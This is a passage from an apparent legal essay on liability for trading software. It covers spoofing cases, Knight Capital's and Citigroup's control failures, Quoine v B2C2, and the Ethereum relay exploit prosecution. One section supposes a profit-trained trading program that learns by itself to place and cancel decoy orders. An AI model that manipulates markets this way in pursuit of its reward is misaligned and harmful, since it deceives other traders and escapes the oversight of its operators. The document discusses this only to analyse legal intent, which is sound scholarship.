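The charges had carried a combined maximum of 380 years. In January 2020 Sarao received one year of home detention, partly because he had helped the government identify other market cheats, as Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports. He had already spent four months in a London jail, and prosecutors asked the judge not to send him back to prison. His lawyers also submitted an opinion from the autism specialist Simon Baron-Cohen, whom The National quotes as saying that Sarao was "playing the game" by the rules he saw other traders using. This supported a lighter sentence but was hardly a defence to the charge, since it accepted that he had spoofed on purpose.

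### Why prosecutors charged the spoofer and not the seller

Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas, made the large sale. Its program sold far more in the crucial minutes than Sarao's did, yet nobody charged the firm. NBC 5 reported that Gary Gensler, then chairman of the CFTC, said there was no suggestion that the seller had done anything wrong. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, called the trades bona fide hedging, meaning that the firm was protecting a portfolio of shares against a fall in the market.

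The difference is in what each program's design showed about its owner's intent. Waddell & Reed wanted to sell 75,000 contracts, and its program placed orders to sell them. Other traders who saw those orders correctly concluded that a big seller was in the market. Sarao's orders led them to the same conclusion, but it was false.

The sale may still have been careless, since the program sold billions of dollars' worth of contracts regardless of price on a day when buyers were already scarce. But carelessness does not amount to fraud or manipulation. Dodd-Frank later prohibited reckless disregard for orderly trading, but only during a market's closing period, and this sale took place in mid-afternoon. Regulators can now penalise firms for poor controls over their trading programs without proving intent to deceive.

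### How far Sarao caused the crash

According to the criminal complaint, Sarao's layered orders made up 20% to 29% of all visible E-mini sell orders in the roughly two hours before the crash. By the end, they nearly equalled all visible buy orders combined. Over the whole day, he modified orders for more than 20 million contracts, while all other traders combined modified fewer than 19 million. His net profit that day was about $879,000.

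The timing weakens the government's claim that Sarao's program helped cause the crash. He cancelled the layered orders at 2:40 p.m., a minute or two before the steepest part of the fall began, and the CFTC had itself alleged that prices typically rebounded when he turned the program off. He kept placing smaller spoof orders by hand until about 2:45, and the earlier pressure may already have discouraged buyers, but these explain the crash less well than a program running throughout it would have.

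In *The Flash Crash* (2016), Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin examined the full order book millisecond by millisecond. They found little or no relationship between imbalances far from the best price, where Sarao's layered orders sat, and later price movements. They considered it "highly unlikely" that he had caused the crash and thought the large sale, in an already unsettled market, was enough to explain it. They also argued that nobody in his position could have foreseen that such orders would cause a crash. But they conceded they could not rule out his influence, because other firms' programs might have been reacting to orders deep in the book, and nobody outside those firms could inspect their code.

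Spoofing that is harmless on calm days can still matter on a day when buyers are already leaving. A commentary in FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case* therefore goes too far in arguing that Sarao could not have caused the crash because he spoofed in the same way on so many other days. Before anyone accused Sarao, CFTC Commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit".

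The civil order's final wording was cautious. Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance in the order book, and the order cited earlier findings that the imbalance had contributed to a loss of buyers, which had contributed to the crash. He was cooperating in the hope of a lighter sentence, so he had reasons to accept this wording whether or not it was accurate. The evidence supports little more than the conclusion that he probably made a fragile market somewhat worse.

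None of this affected his guilt. A spoofer commits the offence when he places the order, even if the price never moves. This makes prosecution much easier, because prosecutors don't have to prove what caused a crash among thousands of interacting programs.

### A manipulator whose orders were real

A program can also manipulate a market with orders that its owner intends to execute. In October 2014 the SEC brought a case against Athena Capital Research, based in New York, that it called its first for manipulation by a high-frequency trading firm.

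Each day the Nasdaq stock exchange holds a closing auction that sets the final price of every stock. According to the SEC (2014), Athena first placed orders in this auction, for example to sell a stock with more buy orders than sell orders. It then bought the same stock on the ordinary market, using an algorithm called Gravy to do much of the buying in the last two seconds of the day. These purchases pushed up the closing price at which Athena sold. In those seconds, Athena accounted for more than 70% of trading in the affected stocks. Other algorithms, called Collars, gave its auction orders priority, so that they were at least partly filled more than 98% of the time.

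Athena's orders were real, so the SEC could not point to an intent to cancel them. It relied on how the algorithms worked together and on what staff wrote about them. In internal emails, staff called the effect on prices "owning the game". Buying a share late in the day is lawful, and even a large purchase that moves the price may be innocent. Without the emails, Athena could more easily have argued that it was only completing its trades before the market closed. The firm paid a $1 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested the theory.

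### What a toolmaker must know

Jitesh Thakkar was one of the outside programmers Sarao hired. His software company, Edge Financial Technologies, built Sarao a custom trading program, including the function that moved orders to the back of the line. In early 2018 prosecutors charged Thakkar with conspiracy to commit spoofing and two counts of spoofing, relating to Sarao's trades on two days in 2013, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Jitesh Thakkar*. They alleged that he knew what the program was for and had agreed to help, but not that he had traded himself.

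Sarao testified for the government at the trial in Chicago in April 2019. After the prosecutors rested, Judge Robert Gettleman acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy because they had not shown any agreement between him and Sarao, as Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019) reports. He let the jury decide whether Thakkar had aided and abetted the spoofing, but called even that a "thin case", according to an article by two defence lawyers in Bloomberg Law. The jurors could not agree, though ten of the twelve reportedly favoured acquittal. The judge declared a mistrial, and about two weeks later the government dropped the case.

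To convict Thakkar as an accomplice, prosecutors had to prove that he intended the spoofing, and therefore that he knew what Sarao planned to do. It isn't enough for a programmer to suspect that a customer might misuse his software. The main alternative to proving actual knowledge is wilful blindness, which treats someone as knowing a fact if he believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. The prosecutors asked the judge to explain this rule to the jury, but he refused, so they had to persuade the jurors that Thakkar actually knew.

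Thakkar's lawyers compared him to a salesman whose customer uses a new phone for a drug deal. Bloomberg Law calls the comparison a little simplistic, and it is, because a phone shop doesn't build each phone to the buyer's specification. The lawyers also said the program had lawful uses, such as creating a type of order that immediately trades whatever is available and cancels the rest. That would explain why a customer wanted automatic cancellation, but it doesn't explain well why a customer would want an order sent repeatedly to the back of the line.

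The prosecutors had difficulty because a suspicious function is stronger evidence of the intent of the person who ordered it than of the person who wrote it. Sarao knew how he meant to trade, while Thakkar could claim that he had delivered what the customer requested without asking why. Thakkar's fee also helped his defense. He earned $24,000 from software that helped Sarao make millions, and a share of the profits would have suggested a much closer interest in the trading.

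Park, by contrast, had heard Coscia describe the orders as decoys, and prosecutors used him as a witness. A toolmaker who receives an instruction like that and keeps working may be an accomplice, but he is also the best available witness against the trader, and prosecutors may prefer his testimony to a second conviction.

### When nobody designs the pattern

Suppose a firm trains a trading program by letting it make millions of trades in a simulated market and rewarding it for profit, without telling it how to trade. By trial and error, the program learns to place large sell orders and cancel them within milliseconds while making small purchases. The firm then runs it on a real exchange, where its cancellation rate and order sizes look just like Coscia's.

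The trading records would be as striking as those in Coscia's case, but they could not support the same inference. A jury could infer Coscia's intent from his programs because he had specified how they should behave. Here the firm specified only the goal of making a profit, which every trader shares. Nobody emailed a request for a "cancel if close" function or used the word "decoy" with a programmer. There may not even be a readable line of code containing the cancellation rule, since a trained model stores what it has learned in a large set of numbers.

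An expert could still find out what the large orders were for by running the program in a simulation where it can't cancel anything and seeing whether it keeps placing them. If it stopped, that would be good evidence that the orders worked only as decoys. But the spoofing statute requires that a person intended to cancel, and the experiment wouldn't show what anyone at the firm intended.

Prosecutors would have to look for that intention in how the staff trained and supervised the program. If engineers rewarded it for moving the price, or penalised it whenever someone filled its large orders, they came close to telling it to spoof. If they noticed the spoofing in tests and released the program anyway, they knew what its orders were for, and a jury could reasonably find that they intended the cancellations. A warning from the exchange could support the same finding about everything the program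 did afterwards.

If nobody at the firm noticed that the program was spoofing, the criminal case probably fails, and a regulator would have trouble too. The CFTC said in its 2013 guidance on the spoofing ban that recklessness is not enough to violate it. The agency's broader rule against manipulative devices covers recklessness, but somebody must still have been aware of the risk. A firm that never studies its program's tactics is therefore safer from a spoofing charge than one that studies them and hesitates over what it finds. Prosecutors could use wilful blindness against a manager who strongly suspected manipulation and told his engineers not to look, but not against one who never thought of the possibility.

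## Punishing the failure to control a program

A firm that never checks what its trading program does may avoid a spoofing charge, but a regulator can still fine it for failing to monitor the program. Financial rules in the United States and Europe require certain firms to limit, test and monitor their trading software. A firm with poor controls breaches these rules regardless of what its staff intended or knew.

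### What the rules demand

The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the rule applies to brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or a similar trading venue. The broker must comply even when a customer's program sends the orders through the broker's connection. A hedge fund that isn't a broker therefore has no duty under this rule, but its broker must be able to block the fund's orders. JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access* describes a narrow exception that lets a broker hand over specific regulatory controls to a client that is itself a broker-dealer, but only if the client is better placed to run them and isn't trading for its own account.

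The rule requires a broker to:

- block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- block duplicate orders and orders whose price or size suggests a mistake;
- have controls designed to ensure compliance with what the SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* calls "regulatory requirements", meaning all the securities laws and exchange rules that apply to market access;
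- keep a written description of the controls and review them at least once a year;
- have its chief executive certify every year that they comply.

The controls only have to be "reasonably designed", and the SEC must show that they were not. It doesn't have to prove that anyone meant harm. The SEC often calls a violation "willful", but in securities law the word means only that the person with the duty knew what he was doing, even if he didn't know he was breaking a rule.

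In the European Union, the MiFID II directive makes investment firms that do algorithmic trading responsible for controlling their programs. Two regulators enforce similar rules in Britain. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the financial soundness of banks and large investment firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) on Citigroup summarises the MiFID II requirements. A firm must test its trading systems fully before using them, and a designated senior manager must authorise each deployment or substantial update. The firm must monitor its trading in real time, run automated surveillance for market manipulation, and be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once. It must also assess its own compliance every year. A firm that outsources its technology remains fully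 responsible, so it can't pass the duty on to the software's maker.

The British wording is stricter than the American. It requires a firm to have "effective" controls that prevent its systems from sending erroneous orders, so a regulator could argue that a single bad order proves a breach. In practice, British regulators have also explained which controls were missing and why a careful firm would have had them, so their cases look much like negligence claims.

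These duties partly cover the trading program that teaches itself to spoof. In Europe, a firm that failed to notice the spoofing would have to explain why its surveillance system had missed it. In the United States, whether a firm has such a duty depends on what the program traded, because the market access rule covers securities such as shares but not the futures that Coscia and Sarao traded.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

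Knight Capital, a broker in New Jersey, handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. Its automated router split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent those to exchanges. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains that Power Peg had originally counted the shares traded for each customer and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router's code without retesting Power Peg. If anyone switched the function on again, it would keep sending orders even after the customer's order was complete.

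In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg, older code that Knight meant to delete at the same time. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked his work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

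From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders and made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't have.

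Senior staff saw the positions growing in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. While looking for the fault, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. That made things worse, because Power Peg was still on those servers and further customer orders now activated it.

Knight lost more than $460 million, which nearly bankrupted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). In October 2013 it agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of the loss, and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. It neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

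A criminal prosecutor would have had a very weak case, because nobody at Knight wanted the trades and unread emails are poor evidence that anyone was aware of the risk. The SEC only had to list the missing safeguards. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, no automatic stop when the firm exceeded its capital limits, and no guidance for staff on when to disconnect a faulty system.

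The SEC also counted the chief executive's annual certification as a violation, because he had certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error and that he believed he was signing the right statement.

### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion. The trader checked the total, but a price feed was down and the system had substituted a price of minus one. The total therefore appeared as minus 58 million, which seemed right.

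A single pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible unless the trader scrolled down. Some were *hard blocks*, which a trader can't override, but most were *soft blocks*, which the trader dismissed all at once. A final box gave the remaining total as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK. The controls reduced the order in stages, as the FCA sets out:

| Stage | Amount stopped | Amount remaining |
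|---|---|---|
| Order as entered | – | $444bn |
| Hard blocks on individual shares | $248bn | $196bn |
| Orders rejected for missing data or closed markets | $7bn | $189bn |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | $163bn | $24.6bn |

An algorithm was spreading the sales over the day, so only $1.4 billion of shares had been sold when the trader cancelled the order about 14 minutes after placing it. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Two teams at Citigroup should have noticed the problem. One was answering clients' questions about the falling market and didn't at first connect the fall with Citigroup. The other sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

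The algorithm had worked as Citigroup expected, so the regulators concentrated on the controls around it. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of an order since 2013. The London desk had none until 13 May 2022, eleven days after the accident. A block like New York's, then set at $4 billion, would have stopped the whole order. The New York block is probably the best evidence in the case, because Citigroup's earlier use of it answers the objection that any missing safeguard looks obvious after an accident.

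The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's trading controls since 2018, according to its *Final Notice* (2024). Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time but never tested how an order passed through all of them. The case was the PRA's first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024).

The FCA found that Citigroup had committed the breaches "negligently or inadvertently", which counted towards a lower fine but was no defence. It started with 15% of the £480.8 million that the relevant trading desks had earned since 2013. It took off 45% after weighing Citigroup's repairs and cooperation against its earlier fines, then took 30% off the remainder because the firm settled early. The resulting fine was £27.8 million. The PRA fined the firm £33.9 million after the same 30% discount.

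The two fines totaled about $78 million, well above the $48 million Citigroup lost on the trades. Germany's regulator added almost €13 million for failures at Citigroup's German firm, which had outsourced its monitoring (Markets Media, *German Regulator Fines Citi for ‘Fat Finger’ Trades*, 2024). Knight's penalty was much smaller, although it lost almost ten times as much as Citigroup.

### Two Sigma's vulnerable models

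A more recent case involved Two Sigma, a New York investment manager that uses computer models to decide what to buy and sell for its clients. According to the SEC (2025), its employees had recognised by March 2019 that some of the models were vulnerable, but the firm did not reasonably address the problem. Prosecutors allege that a researcher, Jian Wu, secretly manipulated models to increase his own pay.

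Two Sigma is an investment adviser, not a broker, so the SEC relied on the firm's duties to act in its clients' interests, supervise staff and have compliance procedures. In January 2025 the firm agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, which also covered a separate breach of a whistleblower protection rule. It had already repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts.

The case against Wu has been slower. Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC-Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025) reports that prosecutors and the SEC brought parallel fraud cases against him in September 2025, eight months after the firm settled. The criminal charges are wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, and the alleged scheme earned him $23.5 million, according to Reuters reporter Stempel. Prosecutors will have to find Wu, who was a fugitive when they announced the charges, and then prove that he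 meant to deceive. The SEC could settle with Two Sigma without waiting for the case against Wu because the firm had left a known weakness in place.

### Why these cases rarely fail

In the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, the judges had to decide who had used the software to enter Amazon's computers. A financial regulator can usually skip that step because the rules already make a particular firm responsible. Finextra's *Nasdaq Helsinki fines Citigroup for fat finger incident* reports that the stock exchange took the same approach, with its disciplinary committee holding the trading member responsible for configuring its systems to stop mistaken orders.

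The rules also require firms to produce much of the evidence. A broker must describe its controls in writing, and a missing or inaccurate description is itself a violation, as it was for Knight. After Citigroup's accident, the PRA could require an independent expert to review the firm's controls. Prosecutors in the Cruise case relied much more on the company's willingness to help.

The regulator also does not have to prove that a bad control caused an accident. In 2026 the exchange Nasdaq Texas fined TD Securities $85,000, partly because the firm had no proper system for reviewing traders' overrides of soft blocks until July 2025, according to FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations*. One of the firm's price limits was also looser than the exchange's guideline, and the firm gave no reasonable explanation, according to FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer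 Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures*.

Firms have strong reasons to settle, since they need the regulator's permission to stay in business and, in Britain, can get a discount on the fine. Knight, Citigroup and Two Sigma all settled, so no court tested whether their controls were unreasonable. Regulators also tend to say little about investigations they drop, which probably makes punishing firms for poor controls look more reliable than it is.

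### Who escapes and who goes unpaid

The duties exist only where a legislature or regulator has created them. No comparable rule requires a paint company to put a hard limit on what its purchasing agent can buy, or specifies how an AI company must contain the agents it tests.

Individuals are seldom punished. The SEC's order penalized only Knight, not the technician who missed a server or the chief executive who signed the defective certificate. The British notices fined Citigroup and not the trader, which seems fair for a typing mistake but also spared the managers who had left London without New York's safeguard. FINRA, American brokers' own regulator, requires people who design trading algorithms to register, according to its *Market Access Rule*. Registration makes them easier to identify and discipline, but prosecutors still needed fraud charges to pursue Wu.

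A fine normally goes to the government, not to the people who lost money. Knight's trades helped move the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, so some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones. The settlement did not compensate the investors who got worse prices. Two Sigma, by contrast, voluntarily repaid its clients.

The New York Stock Exchange also says it compensated traders after a systems failure in January 2023 kept it from running opening auctions for 2,824 securities. It paid the SEC a $9 million penalty in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *NYSE to Pay SEC $9 Million Tied to 2023 Market Outage Turmoil* (2026). If a firm refuses to compensate its victims, they have to bring their own claims, and an investor who got a bad price during a market-wide swing may struggle to prove how much of the loss the firm caused.

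### Whether a firm's own losses are enough

A firm might reply that fines are unnecessary because its own losses already give it enough reason to be careful. Knight lost about 38 times what it paid the SEC, and the additional $12 million is unlikely to have taught it much. The FCA gives this argument some weight, since it treated Citigroup's $48 million loss as a reason to regard the breach as less serious.

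But earlier losses had not led either firm to fix its controls more widely. In October 2011, Knight lost almost $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate live price quotes. It fixed that system without checking whether others could also send mistaken orders. Citigroup lost $2.7 million in May 2018 when it bought 2 million shares for a client without making the matching sale. It improved the controls involved, but four years later the London desk's only limit on an order's total value was a soft block, which a trader could override. After a small loss, firms seem to prevent the same accident from recurring, but the next one may have a different cause.

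A firm's own losses also don't include the harm to others. Other traders bore part of the cost of Knight's and Citigroup's mistakes, and Two Sigma's clients would have borne the losses there if the firm had not repaid them. The argument is weakest for a firm that trades with other people's money, because its software can do a lot of damage before the firm loses anything. Fines haven't solved the problem either. *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the FCA was still warning banks about control failures that had led to unintended trading positions.

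## Knowledge, deception and agreement when programs deal with each other

A regulator can fine a firm for poor controls without asking what anyone there was thinking, but courts usually have to ask in contract, fraud and competition cases. A contract may be void because one side knew the other was making a mistake, fraud normally requires a deception, and a price-fixing case requires an agreement. When programs deal with each other, often nobody is thinking about the transaction when it happens, so courts have had to decide whose thinking to examine, and at what time.

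### What B2C2's programmer knew

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and did about 98% of the market-making on it, constantly offering to buy and sell so that other traders had someone to deal with. Quoine used a program to set these offers from prices on other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, which lost its price feed and stopped placing orders. Over the next six days the remaining orders to trade ether for bitcoin dwindled, according to the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

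Two customers had borrowed ether from the exchange Quoine. With few orders left on the exchange, its software calculated that they might be unable to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. The seller was B2C2, a trading firm whose program normally based its prices on other orders on the exchange. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had given the program a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that it could keep running if there were too few orders to use. The fallback was about 250 times the market rate of roughly 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, the exchange credited B2C2 with some 3,092 bitcoin, then worth more than $3 million, for ether worth about 12 bitcoin.

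Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, although its terms described a filled order as "irreversible". B2C2 sued for breach of contract, and Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a term and the other actually knew of the mistake. If the other party should have known but didn't, a court can set the contract aside only if that party behaved unconscionably.

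Nobody at B2C2 knew that the trades were taking place, so the trial judge examined what the programmer had known, and four of the five appeal judges agreed with this approach. If the court had considered only what people knew when the trades happened, anyone who traded through a program could safely profit from other people's mistakes. The judges could trace the trades to the person who had decided what B2C2's program should do because the program always produced the same output from the same input.

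The majority asked whether Boonen knew or should have known, when he wrote the program, that only someone making a mistake would accept such a price, and whether he meant to take advantage of such a mistake. He didn't need to foresee the particular mistake. The majority considered what he knew from the time he wrote the program until it made the contract. If he had learned of the breakdown during that time and left the program running to exploit it, Quoine would have had a much better defence.

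Boonen had reduced the fallback price twice for legitimate reasons, first to 50 bitcoin and then to 10, and had not seen trades at that price as a real possibility. The trial judge called the programming opportunistic but not sinister. Quoine pointed to an email Boonen sent it the next morning with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". The majority said that the email showed only what he realised after the trades, and that someone who had planned to exploit such a breakdown would not have reacted that way. It held that the main version of the defence also failed because the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract.

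Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he thought such a trader would obviously have recognised a fundamental error. In his view, B2C2 could not fairly keep a windfall just because no human was watching when the trades were made.

Mance's test fits ordinary ideas of fairness better, at least between B2C2 and the two customers. But Quoine had caused the problem and then broken its promise that trades were final, so there was a good case for making it bear the loss. The majority rejected B2C2's separate claim for breach of trust, and the trial judge had already refused to order Quoine to return the bitcoin itself, because the price had risen so much that this would have caused Quoine substantial hardship.

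### Programs whose output nobody chose

Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) describes the decision as one about "deterministic" programs. The majority gave that word two meanings: the program always gives the same output for the same input, and it does only what its programmer told it to do. Both were true of B2C2's program, but only the first may be true of a trained AI model. An engineer can switch off the model's randomness so that the same input always produces the same output, but nobody chose those outputs, because the model learned its behaviour from data.

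If B2C2 had trained a model only to make money, the model might have learned, like the trading program that teaches itself to spoof, that offering an absurd price is occasionally very profitable when few orders remain. A court applying the majority's rule would probably find that nobody had the necessary knowledge, and B2C2 would keep the money.

As with spoofing, an engineer who saw this in tests and released the model anyway would have the knowledge that Boonen lacked. If nobody checked, Mance's question is easier to answer because it concerns the price rather than the program's history. A court could adopt a similar test without inventing much, since one version of the mistake defence already depends on what a reasonable person would have known. But that version also requires unconscionable conduct, and a court would have to decide whether keeping the money is enough.

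### The Norwegian day traders

Unlike anyone in *Quoine*, two Norwegian day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, set out to exploit the other side's software. Finextra's *Norwegian day traders accused of breaking Timber Hill algo and manipulating prices* reports that they faced up to six years in prison for allegedly inflating the share prices of three companies on the Oslo Stock Exchange. The trading ran from November 2007 to March 2008.

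The program they exploited belonged to Timber Hill, part of the American firm Interactive Brokers, and quoted prices for shares that few people traded. It moved its price after each trade by about the same amount regardless of the trade's size. A trader could therefore push the price up with several small purchases, then sell a larger holding to the program at the higher price. According to Information Age, each man worked out the pattern independently, and Larsen told a newspaper that he had not meant to "trick the robot" but that its behaviour was fairly obvious after a few trades.

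A Norwegian court convicted the two day traders of market manipulation in 2010 and gave them suspended prison sentences and fines. They won their appeal, and in May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld their acquittal by three votes to two. Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* reports that, in the court's view, they had acted with full transparency. Expert witnesses had testified that such trading was common. AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing* reports that Norwegian traders came to see them as Robin Hood figures.

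The result is easier to defend as a ruling on deception than on manipulation. Larsen and Veiby placed real orders that everyone could see. They hid only their understanding of Timber Hill's program, and a trader normally has no duty to tell a competitor that its prices are foolish. But real orders can still manipulate a market, as the SEC alleged against Athena, and a small purchase made only to raise a price isn't very different from what Athena did in the last two seconds of the day. Two of the five judges would have ruled against the traders.

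### Twelve seconds on Ethereum

Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made about $25 million in April 2023 by exploiting other people's trading bots, of a kind known as *sandwich bots*. When a sandwich bot detects that someone is about to buy a token on the Ethereum blockchain, it buys first, lets the other purchase push up the price, and sells immediately afterwards. The method is safe only if all three trades happen in that order.

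Ethereum records transactions in blocks. A computer called a validator proposes each block, but most validators use software called MEV-Boost to let specialised builders choose and order the transactions. A relay sits between the builder and the validator so that the validator can't steal the builder's trades. It first shows the validator only a header, a summary of the block. The relay reveals the block's contents only after the validator has committed to the block by signing the header.

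The brothers ran their own validators. According to *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026), they placed eight bait transactions that attracted the bots. Their validator then signed a header in which two important fields contained only zeros. The relay did not check those fields and revealed the block's contents. The brothers replaced some of the transactions with their own, so that the bots bought tokens but could not resell them at a profit.

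Prosecutors charged them with wire fraud and several conspiracies in May 2024. This was the first federal prosecution over such a scheme, and the brothers argued that they could not have known it was a crime. Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grads Charged in $25 Million Ethereum Heist Must Face Trial* (2025) reports that Judge Jessica Clarke refused to dismiss the charges on that ground before hearing the facts.

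The trial in New York lasted about three weeks. Prosecutors said the brothers could be guilty of wire fraud even if they didn't know their actions were illegal, which led to a dispute over the mental state the crime requires, according to DL News. ForkLog reports that the jurors repeatedly asked for definitions of words such as "unlawful" and "misleading". They could not agree after three days of deliberation, and Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025). The prosecutors wanted a new trial as soon as February, according to Bloomberg Government's *MIT Crypto Brothers Should Face New Trial Next Year, US Says* (2025), but Clarke would not set a date until she had ruled on the brothers' request for an acquittal.

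Clarke acquitted them on 16 November 2026. Wire fraud requires a false statement that is *material*, meaning it could influence the recipient's decision. She found that the zeros "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient", because the relay never checked them. The money laundering charge failed too, since it depended on proceeds of fraud. The acquittal is final because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Martin Linen Supply* (1977) that prosecutors can't appeal when a judge acquits after a jury has deadlocked.

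The zeros did serve a purpose, but it supports Clarke's conclusion more than it weakens it. Flashbots, the organisation behind MEV-Boost, explained in 2023 that the zeros made the signed header invalid. When the relay tried to publish the original block, the rest of the network rejected it, which gave the brothers time to publish their own version. The false fields misled neither the relay, which ignored them, nor the network, which correctly rejected them.

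Prosecutors' broader theory was that anyone who runs a validator implicitly promises to behave honestly. Signing a header looks like a promise to publish that block. Clarke accepted that the scheme may have frustrated the spirit of MEV-Boost, but she described Ethereum as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) reports that Peter Van Valkenburgh of the advocacy group Coin Center had feared the theory would let the government impose "its own code of conduct" on validators.

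### Whether outwitting a program deceives anyone

Clarke's ruling leaves open whether someone can commit fraud against a program. If the relay had checked the two fields and released the block because someone had filled them with convincing false values, the lie would have changed its behaviour, and her main reason for acquitting would not have applied. Strangely, this means that someone who lies to get past a program's checks may be guilty of fraud, while someone who exploits a lack of checks may not be.

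The distinction still makes sense if fraud is about lies rather than unfair gains, since someone who takes money through an unlocked door may be a thief but hasn't deceived the owner. Clarke said explicitly that she was not deciding whether the brothers' conduct was right, or whether it broke laws that prosecutors had not charged. Prosecutors might have used the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act instead, but the brothers could have argued that the relay authorised them to see the block by sending it in response to their signature.

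In English law, a person can make a false representation under the Fraud Act 2006 by submitting it to a system or device that responds without human involvement. The Act doesn't require anyone to have believed it. A prosecutor in London could therefore have brought a stronger case over the zeros, but would still have had to prove that the brothers acted dishonestly and meant to gain from the falsehood.

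The rules of the market or platform where programs deal with each other also affect what counts as a lie. Clarke noted that the brothers had not traded "on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. Michael Coscia had traded on such a market, and Congress had banned spoofing by name. The brothers relied on the case of Avraham Eisenberg, who in 2022 drove up the price of a token and borrowed about $110 million against it from Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency platform run by software. A judge acquitted him of wire fraud in 2025 because he had made no false statement to the platform. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) stresses the limits of that result. The platform's design could define what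 its users expected of each other, but the court judged Eisenberg's trades on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market.

### Agreements that software carries out

Competition law mostly prohibits agreements. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against price fixing, requires a contract, combination or conspiracy. A shop that simply watches a rival's prices and matches them breaks no law.

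Using software did not change the requirement of an agreement in *United States v. Topkins* (2015). David Topkins sold posters on Amazon's marketplace and agreed with other sellers to fix the prices of some of them. The sellers used pricing programs to do this, and Topkins wrote code that made his program set prices according to the agreement. He agreed to plead guilty and pay a $20,000 fine. Because prosecutors had evidence of an agreement between people, they could treat the code as the means of carrying it out. Such code can make a cartel more stable, because sellers who check prices automatically have little to gain from secretly undercutting each other.

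The European Union also prohibits *concerted practices*, in which firms knowingly cooperate without a full agreement. In *Eturas* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice considered how software might provide proof of one. Eturas ran an online booking system that many Lithuanian travel agencies used. In 2009 it sent them a message through the system announcing a 3% cap on discounts, then changed the software to apply it. An agency could still give a larger discount, but only by taking extra steps. Lithuania's competition authority fined Eturas and 30 agencies. Some of the agencies replied that they had never read the message.

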